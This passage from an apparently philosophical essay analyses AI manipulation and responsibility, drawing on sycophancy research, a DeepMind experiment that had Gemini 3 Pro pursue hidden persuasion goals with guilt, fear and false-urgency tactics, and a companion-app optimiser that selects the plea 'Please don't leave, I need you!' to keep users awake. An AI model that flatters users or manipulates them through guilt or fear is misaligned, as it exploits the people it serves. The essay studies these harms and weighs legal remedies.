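Sycophancy can also be a by-product of another trait that trainers wanted, as a heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training made models more sycophantic, and that it had a larger effect on prompts in which the user stated a belief. Under the selection condition, this sycophancy is manipulation only if its effect on people also helps to keep it in the model. Identifying manipulation therefore requires comparing versions of the model from before and after each stage of training, as well as finding that it flatters people.

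### More tactics, little more influence

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured tactics and effects together. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India gave their views of a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of one-sided cards. The rest chatted with the model, which had a secret goal of moving their views in a particular direction. In half of these chats, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

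In the policy studies, a second language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

If tactics are what move people, the first group should have moved much further. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts. People "reversed" their view if they started on the opposite side from the cards or the model and ended on the same side. They "strengthened" it if they didn't start on the opposite side and moved at least half of the remaining way to the end of the scale.

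| Outcome | One-sided cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy, the model told to manipulate used tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other version, but it reversed only about three more views in every hundred, a difference that could easily be chance. The two versions also didn't differ significantly in how many people would sign a petition or donate part of their payment. Telling the model to manipulate did change some results on finance and health, but the researchers counted tactics only on policy, so it is unclear how far tactics explain those changes.

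When a chat contained appeals to guilt or fear, people were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing. They were more likely to shift when the model attacked another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt because a person was already resisting. Still, in the companion-app experiment, guilt also did not explain why people stayed.

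The result counts against El-Sayed and colleagues' expectation that process harm usually leads to outcome harm, at least in one short chat with a stranger's chatbot. It fits better with Klenk's point that "manipulative" and "manipulated" need separate accounts. The count of tactics measures how manipulatively the model behaved, which is what a process theorist wants to know. The changes in people's views are closer to what a target-centred theorist wants to know, and neither measure can replace the other.

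When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, a human intended the manipulation. In another version, they wanted the model to change people's minds but didn't ask it to use guilt or fear. In chats with simulated participants, this version used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of its replies, compared with 1.9% for a version whose only task was to help the participant decide. So it seems that giving a model a goal can be enough to produce tactics that nobody asked for.

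This isn't a problem for an agent-centred philosopher, because somebody chose the goal. On Baron's account, a political campaign that set up a chatbot this way would probably be manipulating voters itself.

The model also used tactics far more often with simulated participants than with people. When it had only a goal, tactics appeared in 22.3% of its replies to simulated participants and 8.8% of its replies to people. When the researchers asked for manipulation, the rates were 64.5% and 30.3%. The researchers could push the model harder when no real person was reading, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about the companion-app audit, in which GPT-4o played the user.

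### What the raters were looking for

Counting manipulative tactics requires deciding what qualifies as one. The two people who rated the companion apps' replies agreed almost perfectly, but they were applying categories they had helped to draw up. The most common tactic, found in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Hosts also say this to guests, and someone who considers it ordinary friendliness would classify about a quarter of the replies as manipulative, rather than 37.4%.

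Akbulut and colleagues compared their rating model's judgments with people's. The model gave the same answer as outside experts about 95% of the time on clear cases, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on harder ones. The humans agreed with each other no better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, experts and laypeople scored −0.05 on a small sample of hard cases, and experts and the rating model scored 0.15.

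Better instructions might help, but part of the difficulty comes from the definitions. The researchers define an appeal to fear as stirring up "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. To apply this definition, a rater has to know how big the danger is and how frightened a sensible person would be. The same question arose about Janice's guilt.

A list of tactics can also leave things out. The line about one more thing, which kept people longest in the companion-app experiment, has no obvious place among DeepMind's eight tactics. Nor does flattery, so a model like the withdrawn version of GPT-4o might get a good score. (El-Sayed and colleagues do include flattery in their longer list, as a way of building trust.)

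Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, which show some things and leave others in the dark. One of his examples is a digital health assistant that looks through someone's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." A rater who thinks manipulation is social pressure will immediately identify this as manipulation, but one who thinks it must be hidden may not, because the attempt to shame is open.

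Measurement therefore can't settle what manipulation is, because it has to start with a definition. But the raters in these studies didn't need to know anyone's intentions. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as "deliberately" getting around someone's capacity to reason, and then measure it without checking whether anything was deliberate.

### When the influence might be persuasion

Measuring effects alone can't replace the raters, because an honest adviser with good arguments could also have reversed 46% of people's views on a policy. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. They suggest that people in the finance studies may have changed their minds because a conversation let them go into more detail than the cards did. They also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the richness of an AI system's facts was one of the main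 things that made it persuasive.

The size of an effect also depends on the comparison. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and strengthened 58% of people's views, while the finance cards strengthened only 17%. The model may have looked weak on health partly because it was compared with more effective cards. Results also differed between India and Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If effects alone determined what counts as manipulation, the same message could be manipulation in one country and not in another.

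Evidence of selection has the same limitation. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that order maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program is rewarded for changing what pupils believe and would be useless if it didn't, but nobody would call it manipulative for that reason alone.

The blog post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* concludes that nobody has found a principled way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, and that there may not be one. An AI system that avoided manipulation by never aiming at a particular change in what people believe or want would also be unable to teach well, because a good teacher keeps trying new explanations until the pupil understands. Even plain facts can alter what someone wants.

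That conclusion is about building a rule into very capable future systems, which might exploit any vagueness in it. Someone investigating Ruth's app can use a less precise definition, since raters agree about clear cases. The investigator could start by randomly showing users one of three replies: the plea, a plain goodbye, or an honest invitation such as "I'm a program, so I won't mind if you go, but you can stay if you like." Suppose the invitation keeps people five minutes longer than the plain goodbye, and the plea keeps them forty minutes longer. Then most of the plea's effect comes from something that an honest invitation doesn't provide.

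The next morning, she could ask the people who stayed whether they were glad they had. She could run the optimiser again with a reward that counts only the minutes people were glad about. If the optimiser no longer selects the plea, it probably selected it before because the plea kept people up against their better judgement, regardless of what anyone at the company intended.

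## Who must act when no one is to blame

Suppose the investigator's tests show that the optimiser selected the plea because it kept people up against their better judgement. She also finds that the staff took all the care anyone could have asked for. She can report that the app manipulated Ruth and that nobody at the company deserves blame. But the app will send the plea again tonight unless somebody stops it, and her report doesn't establish who is responsible for doing so.

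### Control over a machine that learns

The debate about such cases goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. This works well for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

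A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that has learned the traffic patterns of an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told it to do this. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had adjusted its own settings in use, and some errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, and that our usual ways of assigning responsibility leave nobody else to hold responsible. The same seems true of the optimiser, which found the plea by trying out goodbyes on users.

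Some critics reply that the executive's long wait was an accident. Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's responsibility. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society bears the loss. But Ruth's plea was less of an accident than either of these. The optimiser kept the plea because it made people stay, while stranding executives was not the reason the lift kept its settings.

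Matthias also thinks that society can't avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, since diagnosing illness, controlling traffic and exploring planets are too complicated for fixed programs. But a fixed program could handle goodbyes. A writer could produce fifty friendly ones in an afternoon, and the company would know the wording of each. So even if nobody is to blame for letting a search program choose the goodbyes, the company could easily do without the program.

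A responsibility gap can also arise without a learning machine. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. Amira's letter supports this, because the councils produced the same kind of gap by copying one another's paperwork.

### Whose plea it was

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a more personal kind of responsibility gap. People who make statements and promises take on obligations to particular listeners. If a friend tells Ruth that the bank is open on Sunday and it is shut, he owes her, not the public, an apology or an excuse. Chatbots also produce sentences that are hard to describe as anything but statements and promises, but nobody seems to owe the listener anything for them.

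Many philosophers answer that a chatbot speaks on behalf of its makers or owners. Löhr accepts this for some cases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes her the apology. But suppose a future Alexa is sold with a warning that it may need a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and she comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and can only tell her that the device is still learning. Löhr thinks Amazon isn't responsible for her cold dinner. So either chatbots don't really make promises, in which case we have no words for what they do, or, as Löhr prefers, we broaden our notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself.

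"Please don't leave, I need you!" is a good test of this argument. If a friend had said it, Ruth could ask her the next day whether she had meant it. There is nobody she can ask about the optimiser's plea. (The company does need its users, but only in the way that a car park does.)

Still, this gap is narrower than it looks. Löhr grants that Amazon becomes responsible if Alexa keeps making mistakes long after it should have learnt to avoid them, because Amazon has then sold a defective product. The cold oven was a single mistake, but the optimiser sends the plea repeatedly because it works, and further learning will only entrench it. So even if nobody owes Ruth an apology as the plea's speaker, the company may have to answer for a product that keeps producing it.

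### Novels, games and chatbots

Löhr's dilemma may also be avoidable. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) treat chatbots as fictional characters whom users bring to life through make-believe. One woman who set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend says she doesn't believe he is real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real". On this view, a chatbot's promise is like a promise in a play, which nobody expects the playwright to keep. We can still ask what the makers of a fiction owe to the people it harms.

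The paper's title alludes to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel whose hero kills himself. After it was published, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe controlled every word before publication, but afterwards he could not change the copies people had bought or control how they read them. Makers of online games control less of what happens in them, but they can watch the players and send out corrections. Chatbot companies have even less control over the content, but they can follow individual conversations and change the product at any time. When the makers of Replika noticed that their chatbots were sexually harassing users, they updated the chatbots.

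Voinea and colleagues hold people responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. A company can meet both conditions without intending harm or being able to predict each reply, because it can foresee *kinds* of harm. This is a good answer to Matthias. Suppose 2% of the goodbyes a language model generates play on guilt. If the optimiser tries 200 goodbyes, the chance that at least one does so is 98%. An engineer can therefore predict that the optimiser will almost certainly try guilt, and will keep it if it works, even though she can't predict which goodbye it will select.

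The design of companion apps makes some harms even easier to foresee. The apps look like ordinary messaging apps, remember past conversations, and may send messages such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". Voinea and colleagues argue that these features weaken the signs that normally separate fiction from life, and that companies have commercial reasons to want this. They recommend that companies remind users that the character is fictional, show them how long they have spent with it, try to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If a chatbot goes on causing grave harm despite these measures, the company may have to withdraw it.

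None of this shows that a careful company is to blame. On their account, blame follows from failing to take reasonable steps, and in the optimiser's version the company took them. But it does show how much "reasonable steps" includes, and that the obligation continues after release. A company might honestly have been surprised by a clinging goodbye before De Freitas and colleagues published their audit, but that would be harder to claim now.

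Monitoring has a drawback, though. To discover that lonely users are staying up late, a company has to study how lonely people talk to its app at night, and a schemer could learn from the same records exactly what to write. That seems a better reason to let outsiders check what the company does with the records than to avoid monitoring.

### Too many people to ask

Others deny that there is a gap, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) does for autonomous AI. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people.

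Kiener uses "responsible" to mean answerable, in the sense that other people can reasonably ask you to explain and justify what you did. He thinks you are answerable for a harm if you caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if you met that obligation perfectly. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but he owes the parents an account of what happened and some acknowledgement of his part in it. It would be disrespectful to tell them that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him.

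Kiener supports this with an idea from John Gardner, that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear. A father who can't take his children to the beach today as he should has a reason to take them tomorrow or, failing that, to make it up to them or apologise. The driver had a reason to keep the child safe, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. (This is not the same as strict liability in law, under which someone may have to pay or face punishment however careful he was. The driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, but he does have to show it.)

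When an AI system does harm, engineers, testers, designers, regulators and users may all have contributed, and all of them may have had obligations to guard against it. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. The problem is a practical one, because nobody can call all these people to account, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

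If forty people worked on the system that sent Ruth the plea, she doesn't want forty explanations. Kiener suggests that somebody can solve the problem by volunteering to answer, because it isn't unfair to demand an answer from a person who has agreed to give one. An earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people could make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI just by declaring it. That seems implausible if nobody was responsible before, but less so if forty people already were. A company can also arrange this in advance by appointing an officer to answer for what the app writes. The hundred firms in the companion-app market share no such officer, so Kiener's problem remains there.

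His condition assumes an obligation to guard against the harm in question. Everyone agrees that drivers must try not to hit children, but it is less settled that the makers of an app must try not to make people feel guilty. An answer may also achieve little. "We did our best, and we failed" might be all that the lorry driver can offer, whereas Ruth also wants the plea to stop. But demanding answers has a clear advantage over looking for culprits, because it can begin before anyone knows whether there is a culprit.

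Matthias and Kiener disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Matthias thinks nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed, Kiener thinks many people owe an explanation, and both could be right about Ruth's evening.

### Stopping, repairing, paying and preventing

Besides explaining the plea, somebody may have to stop it, repair the damage, compensate the people it harmed and prevent the next one. None of these tasks has to wait until blame is settled, and different people may be responsible for them.

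Whoever can switch the program off has the duty to stop the plea, even if that is only the firm that owns the server. Repair might mean telling users what happened, so that they don't go on believing that the app missed them. The company is best placed to tell them because it knows who received the message.

A company may have to return what it gained even when it is not at fault, although compensation looks harder to justify in that case. Suppose users pay by the minute, and the extra minutes they stayed because of the plea have brought in £60,000. If a bank pays money into the wrong account, the account holder has to give it back although she did nothing wrong, and the company's claim to keep the £60,000 seems about as weak as hers. If users lost more than the company gained, insurance might pay the rest. Matthias mentions that society already uses insurance and taxation to spread the cost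 of accidents that are nobody's fault.

Prevention may be beyond any one company, and Iris Marion Young gives the most useful account of this problem. Her *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) discusses the sweatshops that make much of the world's clothing, where people, often teenage girls, may work ten to sixteen hours a day. Under what she calls the liability model, we look for the people whose voluntary actions caused a harm, in order to blame them, punish them or make them pay. Young wants to keep this model for factory managers who break labour laws or hire thugs to beat workers, but it applies to only part of the problem. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and a factory owner may truthfully say that competitors will undercut him if he raises wages. Activists rarely demand that a factory close, because two more are likely to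 open somewhere else.

Young therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, including people who have followed all the accepted rules and are not to blame. This responsibility mainly concerns what people should do next, so it is closer to a teacher's responsibility for her class than to a criminal's responsibility for his crime. It also requires people to question conditions they regard as normal, such as the fashion seasons that put factories under pressure. Young thinks people can fulfill it only by acting together.

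In the companion-app market, a founder who drops the plea on her own makes her app less likely to survive the year. If all hundred firms drop it at once, none loses ground to the others. Investors could help by asking about something other than total minutes. Young reports Onora O'Neill's view that people who can do more have greater obligations, so the investors probably have a greater duty to act than a founder who is about to run out of money.

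Ruth contributes too, because her forty minutes count towards the total that the investors see. It would be absurd to blame her for that, but on Young's account she might share a small responsibility to complain, or to support a rule against such messages, just as people who buy clothes share some responsibility towards the people who sew them.

Young's model can let people off too lightly. According to *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, it leads us to play down how culpable American voters were for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. Similarly, a company that had ignored its own test results could play down its fault by saying that everybody shares the responsibility. Young would have to reply that such a company is liable in the ordinary way, and that its liability does not relieve the others of their responsibility to act.

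Her model also helps more in Amira's case than in Ruth's. Ruth's company can change its optimiser without help. But no single council can easily afford to drop the sentence about a firmer routine, so the councils need a common rule, or a national government that pays for the appeals.

### The algorithm as the manipulator

A common rule has to describe what it forbids, and Jessica Pepp and her colleagues' intention-free concept of manipulation has a practical advantage here because an inspector can apply it without proving what anybody had in mind. A rule that required intent would also reward ignorance, because a company that let a search program choose its messages and never read the ones it chose would be safer than a company that read them. The concept also picks out repeated, systematic influences, which tend to come back after somebody deletes them, as the sentence in Amira's letter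 might.

Pepp and her colleagues call the algorithm itself the manipulator, which could give the people who profit from it a convenient excuse. They reply, on Cardiff University's blog, that companies have to take appropriate precautions with these "potential manipulators" before releasing them. Similarly, an owner who knows that his dog bites is obliged to keep it on a lead, and he can't excuse himself by saying that it was the dog that bit the postman. If an optimiser can manipulate people without anyone telling it to, its owners have to guard against that as well as against their own bad intentions.

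The reply seems right, but precautions before release won't catch a line that the optimiser finds six months later, so companies also need the continued monitoring that Voinea and colleagues recommend. The duty applies whether or not the optimiser counts as a manipulator. A landlord has to have his boiler serviced even though a boiler can't intend harm, and a philosopher who thinks that only minds can manipulate can demand the same care with optimisers. So the practical argument is a good reason to leave intentions out of a rule, but a weaker reason to think that manipulation doesn't require them.

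### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this kind. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies to anyone who markets such a system, puts it into service or uses it. This is close to the arrangement Pepp and her colleagues want, because the system manipulates and the people who release or use it are held responsible.

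The elements of the ban concern different things, and Ruth's optimiser meets only some of them clearly.

| Element | What it concerns | The optimiser's plea |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Process | Met, since the plea is false and works through guilt |
| The word "purposefully", before "manipulative or deceptive" | Fault, if read strictly | Open to dispute |
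| The objective of distorting behaviour | Aim, and so often fault | Not met, but the effect is enough |
| The effect of distorting behaviour | Outcome | Probably met |
| An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Process | Probably met |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Outcome | Met, since Ruth was going to bed |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Outcome | Doubtful |

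The phrase about objective or effect applies to the distortion of behaviour, so a company could argue that the effect is enough for the distortion but that "purposefully" still requires somebody to have chosen the technique on purpose. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, take a broader view. They treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if people designed it to undermine someone's free choice or if it objectively aims to do so. The Commission also recognises that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. That describes what happened in Williams and Carroll's experiment, and it would cover the optimiser. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could read the word more strictly. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November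 2025 would not change the wording of this ban.

The Act's preamble also states that no intention to cause significant harm is required, so the well-meaning adviser could not use good intentions as a defence. It makes some allowance for factors outside the system that a company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled. The company could appeal to this if Ruth had gone back to the app because of a sad song on the radio, but hardly when its own program selected the plea that brought her back.

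The biggest obstacle to using the ban in Ruth's case is the requirement of significant harm, which doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Forty minutes of lost sleep probably isn't enough. A year of such nights might be, especially for someone who was already unwell, but an authority would need evidence of how the app affected people over that year.

Fault matters again when an authority sets the fine, which for a large company can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and what it did to reduce the harm. The schemer's company could therefore pay far more than the optimiser's for the same words. Ruth can complain to the authority in either case, but the Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to seek it under other laws.
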